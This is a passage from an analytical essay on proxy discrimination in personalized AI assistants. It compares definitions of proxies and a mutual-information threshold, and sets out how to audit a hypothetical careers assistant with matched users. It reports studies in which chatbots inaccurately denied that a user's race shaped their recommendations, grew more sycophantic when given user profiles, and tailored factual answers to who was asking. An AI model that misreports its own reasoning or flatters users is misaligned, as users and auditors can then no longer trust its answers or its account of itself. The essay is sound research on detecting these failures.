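On historical accounts, whether P is a proxy for S depends on how the two came to be connected. Hellman once proposed that P is a proxy if it correlates with S and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher, defends a related view in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group. Johnson doesn't require P and S to correlate today.

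These accounts handle Unintentional Redlining well, since past discrimination plausibly explains much of the link between race and zip code in the United States. They do worse with Hellman's simpler version of the Facebook case, in which the group supports people with a particular genetic disease. Such people would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them, so past injustice doesn't explain the link between membership and the disease. Yet charging members more seems very close to charging people for their genes.

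Most of the evidence an auditor needs is also outside the company. Suppose women write "I was wondering whether" more often than men. The link between the phrase and gender may have begun with discrimination if women learned to soften their requests because people punished them for being direct, but not if the phrase is only a habit of speech. An auditor can't tell which is true from logs or experiments on the model.

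### Signals that someone chose for their effect

On the intention account, which underlies *Feeney*, P is a proxy for S only if someone selected it because of its link with S. This account fits the original form of redlining, in which lenders refused to serve Black neighbourhoods to avoid Black customers. But neither the Facebook case nor Unintentional Redlining would involve a proxy, because nobody chose the signal in order to reach a protected group. As Hellman notes, machine learning would almost never produce a proxy on this account, since developers seldom tell a model to find a substitute for race or sex.

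The account can also cover attempts to help a group. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal funds about neutral criteria such as "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The memorandum treats such criteria as unlawful proxies if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. Under that guidance, a federally funded careers service would be using an unlawful proxy if it chose a neutral signal because the signal would raise w for women.

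### Why the definitions disagree

Hellman (2025) concludes that all of these accounts describe real uses of the word "proxy", and that no fact about proxies can show which is correct. She thinks people who ask whether P is a proxy usually want to know whether the law should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on S. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects the trait.

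She illustrates how views of discrimination differ with a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring. He unconsciously rates Jamal's application lower because Jamal is Black, and hires Jane, who is white. If discrimination requires acting on a reason one accepts, Jack has not discriminated by race, and only the intention account of proxies is available on this view. If race only has to cause the treatment, he has discriminated, and the statistical and historical accounts are available too.

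Hellman takes the causal view. She also thinks that race and sex have special protection because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. In her view, a signal should therefore count as a proxy if it is causally linked to the trait and using it would express something similar to using the trait itself. One of her examples is a hiring system that marks down graduates of Wellesley. Most people know it is a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Zip code is a closer case, which depends on how far the public associates lending by neighbourhood with race. A university's preference for students whose parents didn't go to college is not a proxy for race in her view, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students, because the preference is much less likely to demean anyone.

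The answers would change if discrimination law were meant to prevent stereotyping, which Prince and Schwarcz include among its purposes. A signal would then be objectionable if it led the model to treat a woman as a typical woman, whatever the signal expresses. This view seems to fit personalized reward models better, because users almost never see which signals affected the responses they get.

According to Tschantz, Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole were reluctant to condemn a proxy so covert that it couldn't reinforce anyone's prejudices, but they recognized that somebody would eventually discover it. In an audited system, discovery is likely fairly soon.

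*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race. Courts have applied the label to location and ancestry but declined to apply it to some hairstyles strongly associated with race. When the law doesn't define the term, the programmer who chooses the input data decides by intuition what counts as a proxy. A developer should at least record which definition the company used and why.

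Tschantz treats whether a signal is a proxy for a protected trait as a matter of degree. The case for calling it a proxy gets stronger as more of these conditions hold: the signal can predict the trait, the model uses the signal, the results differ by trait, the use of the signal causes that difference, and the model uses the signal because it predicts the trait. Tschantz finds no combination of conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and no firm cutoff. An auditor can investigate each condition separately and report which ones hold, though this won't produce a verdict.

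### A numerical threshold

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed in 2026 that the law should measure the system's output and stop asking which input is the proxy. The measure is mutual information, which tells how much one learns about one variable by observing another. If s is a user's sex and d is the answer the user sees, then:

I = Σ p(s, d) · log₂ [p(s, d) / (p(s) · p(d))]

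The sum runs over every combination of sex and answer. Suppose half of the users are women, and the assistant shows answer A to 80% of the men and answer B to 80% of the women. Men who see A and women who see B are each 40% of all users, and the other two combinations are 10% each. If the answer were unrelated to sex, all four would be 25%.

Each of the two common combinations is therefore 1.6 times as frequent as expected by chance, and contributes 0.40 × log₂ 1.6 = 0.271 bits. Each of the two rare ones is 0.4 times as frequent as expected, and contributes 0.10 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.132 bits. Adding all four contributions gives I = 0.278 bits.

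The mutual information between the answer and the user's sex can be at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the answer reveals the user's sex with certainty. Swisher calculates the same measure for a hiring tool that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Swisher suggests a possible ceiling of 0.1 bits, or 10% of the maximum where a trait has more than two categories. A system above the ceiling would be presumptively discriminatory, and the company would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists.

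| How often the answer matches the user's sex (balanced population) | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 68% | 0.10 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A limit of 0.1 bits is lenient. In the earlier example where 40% of the women and 60% of the men saw answer A, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that Swisher uses as a model, a hiring practice is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If seeing answer A counted as selection, the women's rate would be 67% of the men's, which is below that threshold.

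Mutual information can also be low for a blatant proxy that affects few people. Suppose the assistant shows answer B to the ten graduates of women's colleges and answer A to the other 990 users. Everyone who sees B is a woman, but the mutual information between answer and gender is only 0.01 bits because seeing A reveals so little about a user's gender.

A more basic objection is that a model could exceed the threshold just by following real differences in preference. Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women in some population prefer A. One assistant correctly learns each user's taste from that user's own choices. Another ignores users' choices, guesses their sex correctly 80% of the time, and shows A to everyone it classifies as a man. Both show A to 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so both score 0.278 bits.

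The first assistant shows A to all 100 women who prefer it, while the second shows it to only about 20 of them, if its mistakes are unrelated to taste. An auditor can detect this difference by calculating the mutual information separately for users who prefer A and users who prefer B. It is zero in both groups for the first assistant and well above zero for the second.

Swisher's threshold doesn't include this step. The essay does say that mutual information isn't a universal measure of fairness, and the company could try to rebut the presumption. But it would have to show a "compelling interest", which is hard if its only argument is that people get the answers they like. The threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which systems to investigate than for deciding which ones discriminate.

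Fagan proposes that developers compare models and, when two are equally accurate, use the one that relies less on proxies. Lawmakers could later add fixed caps as they learn more. This approach suits personalization well because a developer can always compare a personalized model with a version that ignores the user. Eldagla and colleagues found that user terms did not reliably improve predictions for real people. A company with the same result could remove a user vector that carries information about sex without losing accuracy.

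### Three signals in the careers assistant

Suppose three signals each lower w in the hypothetical assistant: attendance at a women's college, a learned user vector that correlates with sex, and a stated wish for part-time work. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 women and 50 of the 500 men ask for part-time work. The table applies each account to each signal. For Swisher's test, it assumes that the signal alone determines who sees B.

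| Account | Women's college | Learned user vector | Wish for part-time work | Fact the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Whether the signal is more common in one sex |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy | Depends on what it adds to sex | Mostly not | Whether the signal predicts choices among users of the same sex |
| Historical | Probably a proxy | Unclear | Probably a proxy | What created the link between the signal and sex |
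| Intention | Not a proxy, unless someone chose it to reach women | The same | The same | Why the developers included the signal |
| Hellman (2025) | Proxy | Probably not | Depends on the use | Whether sex causes the signal, and what using it expresses |
| Swisher | Below the threshold (0.01 bits) | Above it if answers match sex more than about 68% of the time | Below the threshold (0.01 bits) | How many women and men see each answer |

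The women's college is the easiest case, despite its low score on Swisher's test. The historical account probably covers it, since many American women's colleges opened when leading universities admitted only men. The argument that some learned features amount to direct discrimination in Europe also applies most easily here. Unless graduates have tastes that other women don't share, the assistant learns only that the user is a woman, and the developer should remove the signal.

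For the learned vector, the auditor can compare how well sex alone, the vector alone, and the two together predict choices that the model has not seen. Guessing B for every woman and A for every man would be right 60% of the time in this population. If the vector alone is also right 60% of the time and adding sex doesn't help, the vector seems to contain little beyond sex, although the auditor would still need to check where the vector came from because of the overlap problem. If the vector alone is right 67% of the time and adding sex raises this only to 68%, the vector mostly contains information about individual taste.

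The result of a proxy test may change as the assistant learns about a user. A new user's vector may come almost entirely from a group prior, while an established user's reflects many choices. Auditors should therefore test the two groups separately.

It may also help to examine parts of the vector. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a component of a model's behaviour that correlates closely with the protected trait and influences the output. A vector could pass as a whole because most of it concerns writing style, while one direction in it tracks sex and determines the career advice. (How to measure whether a vector carries a trait is a separate technical problem.)

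Hellman's approach seems too lenient here. An unlabelled vector of numbers has no public meaning, so using it probably doesn't demean anyone in her sense. But this would let a developer avoid a proxy finding by replacing a recognizable signal, such as Wellesley, with an obscure one that has the same effect. The historical account is hard to apply, because the auditor would have to explain why thousands of users made the choices that shaped the vector.

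The accounts disagree for a better reason when the signal is a wish for part-time work. Suppose that 80% of women who want part-time work prefer B, compared with 55% of other women, and that the figures for men are 76% and 36%. The signal predicts taste within each sex, so it is mostly not a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's account. It probably is a proxy on the historical account, because past discrimination at work and at home may help explain why more women than men ask for part-time hours. The assistant would then need a strong justification for responding to something the user explicitly asked for.

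Whether the request is used as a proxy depends largely on what the assistant does with it. If a woman asks for part-time work and the assistant looks for part-time jobs, it is doing what she asked. If it also lowers w, it assumes that someone who wants fewer hours wants a less ambitious career. That assumption resembles an old stereotype about working mothers, so Hellman might well treat this use as a proxy while accepting the job search. In the hypothetical figures, the assumption would also be wrong for 20 of the 100 women who asked, because they want a senior role with shorter hours.

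## Telling tailoring from unequal treatment

When a user asks for part-time jobs, an assistant that searches for them is doing ordinary tailoring. If it also assumes that she wants a less ambitious career, it is guessing based on people like her, and most claims of unequal treatment begin with this kind of guess. The two are hard to separate in practice because a personalized reward model can combine them into a single score.

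### How a group prior changes the advice

Suppose the hypothetical assistant sorts new users into two groups and starts each user at their group's average taste for ambition, which is 0.70 in one group and 0.40 in the other. Individual tastes vary around each average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Every choice a user makes gives the assistant a noisy reading of that user's taste, with a standard deviation of 0.4. (Real choices would call for the Bradley–Terry formula, but noisy readings show the same effect with simpler arithmetic.)

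If m is the group's average, n is the number of choices and c is the average reading from those choices, Bayes' rule gives:

w = (k · m + n · c) / (k + n), where k = 0.4² / 0.2² = 4

The group average therefore counts as much as four of the user's own choices.

Two users, one from each group, make the same four choices, which average 0.52. The user from the higher group then has w = (4 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.52) / 8 = 0.61, and the user from the lower group has w = (4 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.52) / 8 = 0.46. These are the two values of w from the earlier example of shared reward directions, and they lead to opposite advice.

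| Choices so far (hypothetical) | w, higher group | w, lower group | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | A and B |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.46 | A and B |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A and a tie |
| 36 | 0.54 | 0.51 | A and A |

The user from the lower group has to make 21 choices before reliably seeing the answer that those choices supported from the start. Many real users might never make that many, since PRISM's participants averaged fewer than six conversations each. If the choices averaged exactly 0.50, the two users would never get the same answer.

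The group's share of the estimate is k / (k + n), which falls from a half after four choices to a tenth after 36. A developer can log this share with every answer. An auditor can also recalculate w with the same starting value for everyone and see whether the answer changes.

This calculation measures how much the group affected an answer, but not whether the effect was acceptable. Several tests of acceptability seem natural, but each works well in some cases and badly in others.

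### Whether the user stated the trait

A user who writes "as a woman going into engineering, how do I find a mentor?" has made her sex part of the question, so an answer that ignored it would not address what she asked. If the assistant had only guessed her sex from her name, there would be much less reason to think she wanted the answer to depend on it.

Chatbots don't reliably make this distinction. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on choosing a US university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. Others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning an organization that mainly serves Black communities, or used a dialect associated with a racial group. The team measured what share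 of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race. For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, this share rose when the request hinted at their race and rose more when it stated their race. Dialect alone had little or no effect.

However, when a user states a trait, not every use of it is acceptable. A user may mention maternity leave only to explain a gap in her CV. Even when users in the experiment asked the chatbots to consider their race, the chatbots could respond with a stereotype. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, so the model was steering users towards a small part of where Black people live.

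An inference can also be correct and welcome. Someone who asks which painkillers are safe at 20 weeks has not said she is pregnant, but a chatbot that fails to infer it could give her dangerous advice.

### Whether the difference is one of style or substance

Dialect matching is the best case for allowing differences in style. Suppose two people ask how a pension works, one in formal English and the other in African American English. If the assistant explains the same rules to each in a register similar to their own, neither loses any information. Users might still find the imitation condescending, so developers would do well to let them turn it off.

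In practice, the substance can change along with the style. When Kantharuban and colleagues varied only the dialect of a request, the chatbots' reasons for recommending a university changed. Although the users described the same concern about cost and had similar test scores, the chatbots were more likely to mention lenient admissions standards to those whose dialect suggested they were Hispanic, and part-time work opportunities to those whose dialect suggested they were Black.

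Style can also matter by itself, especially in advice. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked three models to write persuasive messages about energy policy for men or women of various ages, keeping the position the same across groups. The messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people were warmer and more hedged. The gaps grew when the prompt also gave a theme and a region. Because Islam told the models whom to target, the results don't show that an ordinary assistant would do this unprompted.

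Part of Islam's measure is easy to apply to the careers assistant:

certainty = (certain words − hedging words) / (certain words + hedging words)

"You must apply for the senior role, and you will interview well" scores 1, while "You might apply for the senior role, and you could interview well" scores −1. Both are versions of answer A, so an auditor who only counted how often each group saw A would find no difference. But a user who reads the hedged version is probably less likely to apply.

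### Whether anyone is worse off

Discrimination law generally asks whether someone received less favourable treatment, which is easy to judge when the answer is an amount of money. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations from PRISM and added the same question to the end of each, one whose right answer didn't depend on who was asking. The two models they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. The average differences were small, at most just over $400, but they clearly disadvantaged non-White users.

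Their medical results are harder to judge. The researchers asked both models whether to see a doctor about various symptoms, after a doctor had confirmed that the answer shouldn't depend on the patient's demographics. Both were more likely to recommend medical attention to most groups of non-White users than to White users. The models clearly treated the groups differently for no good medical reason, but it is unclear which groups were worse off. The difference could have meant more careful advice for non-White users, or needless and expensive trips to the doctor.

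On nearly half of the medical questions, Llama 3's probability of answering "yes" showed a statistically detectable difference between Black and White users, but the difference often wouldn't change the answer. The team had also selected the questions on which each model was least certain. Each prompt included a whole earlier conversation, so what people had talked about may explain some of the differences.

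The two career answers raise the same difficulty. It may help to ask whether the woman would swap answers with the man if she saw both. Economists call a division of goods envy-free when nobody prefers someone else's share. The idea suits advice well because the auditor doesn't have to decide which answer is better, though users do have to be shown an answer they would normally never see.

### Whether users can see it, change it and endorse it

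A careers assistant could show "We think you prefer steady jobs" beside a button to change that guess. This is far better than hiding it, and it would solve much of the problem for an established user whose own choices produced the estimate.

Asking the assistant whether race affected its answers is a poor substitute for checking the logs. Kantharuban and colleagues asked chatbots after each set of recommendations, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots said yes at most 7.7% of the time. Yet when Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users averaged 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no racial cue. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be more open, but an auditor should still trust the logs over the assistant's own account.

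A visible setting also doesn't excuse an unequal default. If women start at "prefers steady jobs" and men don't, women have to find and change a setting to get what men receive automatically.

Perhaps the most attractive test is whether the user would endorse the difference. It works well for the engineering mentor, and it allows for people who want their background to count. But people also endorse answers that flatter them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 US students, who each made an average of 90 requests to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose posters had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

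Without information about a user, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 30% of the time. A short profile summarizing the student's earlier conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Not all of the agreement came from personalization, since unrelated artificial conversations also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points for three models.

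Many of these students might have been pleased with the answers, even though they had received worse advice. Under a stricter version of the test, the user must still endorse the answer after learning how the system produced it. The woman might be happy with answer B until she learns that she got it because the assistant inferred she was a woman.

### How much is at stake

If a bad guess leads the assistant to recommend a dull podcast, the user loses a few minutes, but if it leads the assistant to leave out a senior job, the user could lose years of higher pay. It makes sense to require better evidence as the stakes rise, and to avoid guessing protected traits at all when the stakes are high.

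But high stakes can also be a reason to take sex into account. Since 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended a lower starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women than for men, because women tend to clear the drug more slowly. A chatbot that gave everyone the men's dose would endanger some women. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) proposes that health advice shouldn't vary by gender unless the disease is specific to one gender. This rule is slightly too strict, because insomnia affects both sexes but the recommended starting dose of zolpidem differs between them.

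The dose and the career advice both rely on averages that are wrong for some women. They differ mainly in whether the assistant could learn what it needs to know. It can't measure how quickly a woman's body clears a drug, but it can easily ask whether she wants to try for the senior role. This difference seems a better guide than any of the tests above, because it explains why sex can be relevant to a prescription and still be a bad basis for career advice.

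If sex matters to the dose, the chatbot should ask for it instead of guessing, because guesses from chat histories are often wrong, as described earlier.

### The accuracy defence of group priors

The most serious argument for group priors is that they make the system more accurate on average. To see how large the gain can be, suppose the two hypothetical groups are equally large and their members' tastes are normally distributed. About 31% of the lower group then have a taste above 0.5 and would be better served by answer A, while 16% of the higher group would be better served by B.

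Before users have made any choices, a model that uses group priors shows B to everyone in the lower group and A to everyone in the higher group. If it instead started everyone at the overall average of 0.55, everyone would see A. The table shows how many users would get the wrong answer, meaning the one that doesn't match their taste.

| First advice (hypothetical) | Wrong, lower group | Wrong, higher group | Wrong, all users |
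|---|---|---|---|
| Group priors | 31% | 16% | 23% |
| Same start for everyone | 69% | 16% | 43% |
| Same start, after three direct questions | 27% | 18% | 23% |

Group priors nearly halve the mistakes, so a developer could fairly say that refusing to use them would mean giving more people bad advice for the sake of a principle.

The law, however, also restricts accurate generalizations. The pension fund in *Manhart*, discussed earlier, was right that women live longer on average, but charging them more was still unlawful. In Europe, the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling (2011) ended an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported it. Both decisions protect people like the 31% in the lower group who want the senior role but get cautious advice because of what other members of their group prefer. They would have seen answer A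 if the assistant had ignored their group.

However, ignoring groups doesn't make a system neutral. When the system starts from the same point for everyone, 69% of the lower group get the wrong answer. If that group made up only a tenth of users, the overall average would be 0.67 and 21% of all users would get the wrong answer. The system would look more accurate, but the lower group's error rate would still be 69%.

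Kantharuban and colleagues make a similar argument from their experiment. Requests with no racial cue produced recommendations much like those that White users received. White users therefore got similar results whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to say more about themselves to get tailored ones. This evidence is suggestive at best. Most US university students are White, so the universities on even a neutral list would have mostly White students, and a Black student doesn't necessarily want a university with more Black students. The researchers also didn't ask real applicants which lists they found useful.

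Asking the user is often the best answer to both sides. In the table's last row, the assistant starts everyone at 0.55, asks three direct questions and treats the replies as ordinary choices. It makes about as many mistakes overall as it did with group priors, and fewer in the lower group. Combining group priors with the three questions could reduce mistakes to about 19%. The developer would have to justify using group priors for that gain of about four percentage points, which shrinks with every further choice the user makes.

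In practice, a group label may improve accuracy much less than in this example. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to make four small open models answer survey questions the way 13 US groups do, including men, women, Democrats, Republicans and people with low incomes. On average, the models preferred the group's most common answer 39.8% of the time before any adaptation and 40.9% when the prompt named the user's group. Training each model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on thousands of preference pairs built from the group's survey answers raised the average to 47.1%. Gains varied by group, with 13 points for Democrats and 7 for Republicans.

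Even the higher figure only measures agreement with a group's most common answer. A model that better predicts what most women will say does not help a woman who disagrees with them. A company that relies on the accuracy defence therefore needs to show that adding the group prior predicts individual users' choices better than using their own earlier choices alone.

### Politics as the hard case

Political views affect what people want from an answer more often than most protected traits do. Someone who asks for a newspaper recommendation or an explanation of a tax proposal may reasonably want the answer to take their politics into account. But guessing a person's politics can be legally risky in Europe, though few US laws protect political opinion. An assistant that always follows a user's views may also leave them with a distorted picture of the world.

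It is also harder to separate the person from the group, because a political label summarizes opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of opinion and identity separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models 450 short news items on policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right. In some prompts, the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. Other prompts gave only a description of the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and no opinion on the issue. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, then scored how far each response moved to the left or right.

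A model that shifted a lot in response to opinions didn't necessarily shift much in response to labels, and vice versa. An auditor who only tests whether the assistant gives in to users' arguments could therefore miss a system that stereotypes users. When a prompt contained both opinions and labels, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu studied a case in between. They gave ChatGPT a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, which matched either typical Republican or typical Democratic views, but never told it which party the user supported. They supplied the opinions either through custom instructions, where users write what ChatGPT should know about them, or through its memory of earlier chats. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account where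 they had supplied no opinions.

ChatGPT gave different answers to two users who asked for three ways to improve America. It recommended securing the border to the user whose custom instructions expressed Republican views, and clean energy and electoral reform to the one whose instructions expressed Democratic views. It also suggested church programs and border enforcement to the Republican user when asked how to improve the world, although that question didn't mention America. The users had said nothing about immigration or religion, so ChatGPT was filling in the rest of a typical Republican's opinions. Those guesses could be wrong, because a person who opposes gun control may well favour more immigration.

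The team also measured word overlap, the share of all distinct words in two answers that appeared in both. The average overlap with the neutral account's answers was 31–32% for Democratic views and 25–26% for Republican views. This fits other evidence that ChatGPT's default leans left, but the team tested only one model and usually collected a single answer per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

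ChatGPT's memory caused a further difference. It saved the other user's support for diversity programs after one message, but saved the Republican user's opposition only after 20 messages and a direct instruction from the researchers to remember it. With only one account for each side, this may also be due to chance. If it were a general pattern, conservatives would have to work harder than liberals to get the same personalization.

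Jain and colleagues tested political tailoring on students. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained government policies on topics such as abortion and taxes, with and without two weeks of the student's own conversations. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. The conversations made no significant difference on average, but an audit that checked only the average would have missed an effect that depended on what the model had guessed about the student. When a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated closer to the student's views than when it had made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

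Models don't always shift their answers towards the user's politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports an experiment in which models adopted a conservative position 37.0% of the time when a left-wing user defended it, but only 10.8% of the time when a radical-right user did. Both users defended the same position, so bias against it can't explain the difference.

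Political alignment can also affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. Zhao and colleagues gave their adapted models Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The prompts did not indicate which group the writer belonged to. After DPO training, the models aligned with Democrats affirmed the writers more warmly than those aligned with Republicans, by an average of 0.27 points on a five-point scale.

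The versions also differed on factual questions. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the versions aligned with Democrats replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on about 10% of questions, and those aligned with Republicans on about 13%. The team trained each version only once and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. But a company that gives conservatives and liberals different versions of an assistant can't assume that only the political answers will differ.

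### Tailoring emphasis and tailoring facts

A sensible rule for politics is that an assistant may adapt its emphasis to the concerns a user has expressed but should give everyone the same facts. ChatGPT came fairly close to this in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study. Its answers about the effects of climate change and its lists of recent scientific developments were nearly the same for everyone, though its political priorities differed a good deal between users.

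Kearney and colleagues found that models' answers to factual questions can also vary with who is asking. One question was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Across such questions, both models were more likely to give older people the answer associated with conservatives, and to give women the answer associated with liberals. These changes in probability were mostly small, but they can't count as tailoring because the correct answer doesn't depend on who asks.

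The user's choice of words can have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Swapping one contested term for another in the same question reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. A user who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" may have revealed their politics, but hasn't asked for a different account of the tax.

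Omissions are harder to classify, because one user's answer can be entirely true and still leave out the main argument against that user's view. Fu and colleagues score the omission of one side's facts or arguments separately from loaded wording that favours one side. An auditor can make the same distinction by listing the factual claims in each answer.

Suppose two users ask the careers assistant whether to join the union at a new job, and it has guessed that one is conservative and the other is a socialist. It may be acceptable to start with membership fees for the conservative and pay bargaining for the socialist, especially if they have mentioned these concerns themselves. But if the assistant never tells the conservative that the union negotiates pay, or never tells the socialist what membership costs, it has withheld something that user needs to decide.

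## Testing the system with matched users

An auditor can use a matched-user test to find out whether the careers assistant gives women more cautious advice. The auditor sends the assistant the same request from two users who differ only in a cue to their sex. Economists test employers the same way, by sending out identical job applications under different names and counting the replies.

Differences in the answers that matched users receive are easy to misread. An assistant may answer the same user differently on two occasions, and a name reveals other things about a person besides their sex. Most of the work in a matched-user test goes into ruling out such explanations.

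### Choosing requests and building the histories

The requests should be ones that real users send, and both matched users must send them word for word. Each group must also get the same set of requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, came close to a false finding when they had five models judge job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, the smaller sample happened to put the two groups' names on different applications. Black applicants seemed to do worse than White ones by 0.32, but the gap shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications.

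A small drop in w changes the careers assistant's advice only when w is near 0.5, so an auditor who sends only clear-cut requests may find nothing. It makes sense to add some requests where w is near 0.5 and report their results separately, because a rate based on those requests alone would exaggerate the problem in ordinary use.

Testing a personalized model also requires a user history. The auditor might write a dozen short conversations in which the user talks about work and chooses between pairs of answers. The female-coded and male-coded versions have the same career and choices, and differ only in the cue to the user's sex, such as a first name or a mention of a women's or men's running club. If the choices differed too, the auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant had responded to the user's sex or preferences. It is useful to test versions with zero, four and 20 choices, since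 a group prior has the most influence on new users.

This design assumes that the model can receive the cue. A system that learns only from which answers people pick in a fixed survey does not receive their names. For such a system, the auditor must determine whether it gives too much weight to choices that are more common among women, which requires the test of proxy reliance described below.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing cues such as names, writing style or dialect, and explicit statements like "I go to church", both alone and combined. It also advises using cues that would plausibly appear in a real chat, because a history in which the user mentions being a woman in every message might produce bias that no real user would encounter.

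The auditor should include some pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. If swapping chess for photography changes the advice as often as swapping a man's name for a woman's, sex probably does not explain the changes.

### Deciding what to measure

Auditors should write down the main outcome before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep comparing tone, length, salary figures and reading level until they find a difference. For the careers assistant, the obvious main outcome is the share of requests for which the user sees answer A.

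A reward model lets the auditor measure something finer as well, the margin between the two scores:

m = r(A) − r(B), and Δm = m(female-coded history) − m(male-coded history)

For every request, the log should record Δm and whether the chosen answer flipped. In the assistant, the margin is 4w − 2. Suppose the female-coded history lowers w by 0.1 for two requests.

| Hypothetical request | w, male-coded | w, female-coded | Margin | Δm | Answer shown |
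|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.2 to 0.8 | −0.4 | A both times |
| Close case | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 to −0.2 | −0.4 | A, then B |

The margin falls by the same amount in both cases, but only one user sees different advice. An auditor who counted only flips would miss the fall in the clear case, and that fall could change the advice if the assistant later drafted a stronger version of answer B. If the company also uses the model for RLHF, the margins matter even without flips, because the size of the scores affects training.

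The test is worth running twice. In one run, both users get the same stored drafts, so any difference comes from the reward model. In the other, the assistant writes new drafts for each user, as it would in real use.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the answer changes when nothing about the user changes. A reward model that scores stored drafts usually gives the same scores each time, unless it draws a new random vector for each answer, as VPL does. An assistant that writes new drafts each time gives much less consistent answers.

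In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent for clinical decisions ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs for each patient. If eight runs recommend admission and two don't, 8 × 2 = 16 of the 45 pairs disagree. Overall, 8.7% of pairs disagreed, but the rate ranged by question from 2.2% (sending a patient to intensive care) to 17.9% (urging caution with controlled drugs). Five other models had overall rates between 2.5% and 23.7%, so an auditor can't use a noise floor measured on another system, or even on another question.

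Turning off random sampling (a "temperature" of zero) eliminated the disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that the team ran on its own computer, but repeated runs of a model on a commercial service still disagreed about 2% of the time. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the original agent's noise. However, real users see the answer from a single run, so an auditor who uses voting is testing a different system from the one they use.

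Comparing the flip rate between matched users with the noise floor can hide a large effect. Suppose the man has a 50% chance of seeing answer A and the woman has a 40% chance. Two runs for the man will differ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. A run for the man and a run for the woman will also differ 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of the time. The flip rate equals the man's noise floor, even though the woman is ten percentage points less likely to see A.

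Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general relation. If δ is the difference between the two users' chances of seeing A, then:

expected flip rate = average of the two users' noise floors + δ²

In this example the woman's noise floor is 48%, so the average noise floor is 49%, and δ² adds one point. Because the effect is squared, a flip rate close to the noise floor is poor evidence of equal treatment. The direction of the flips is much more informative.

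### A worked example

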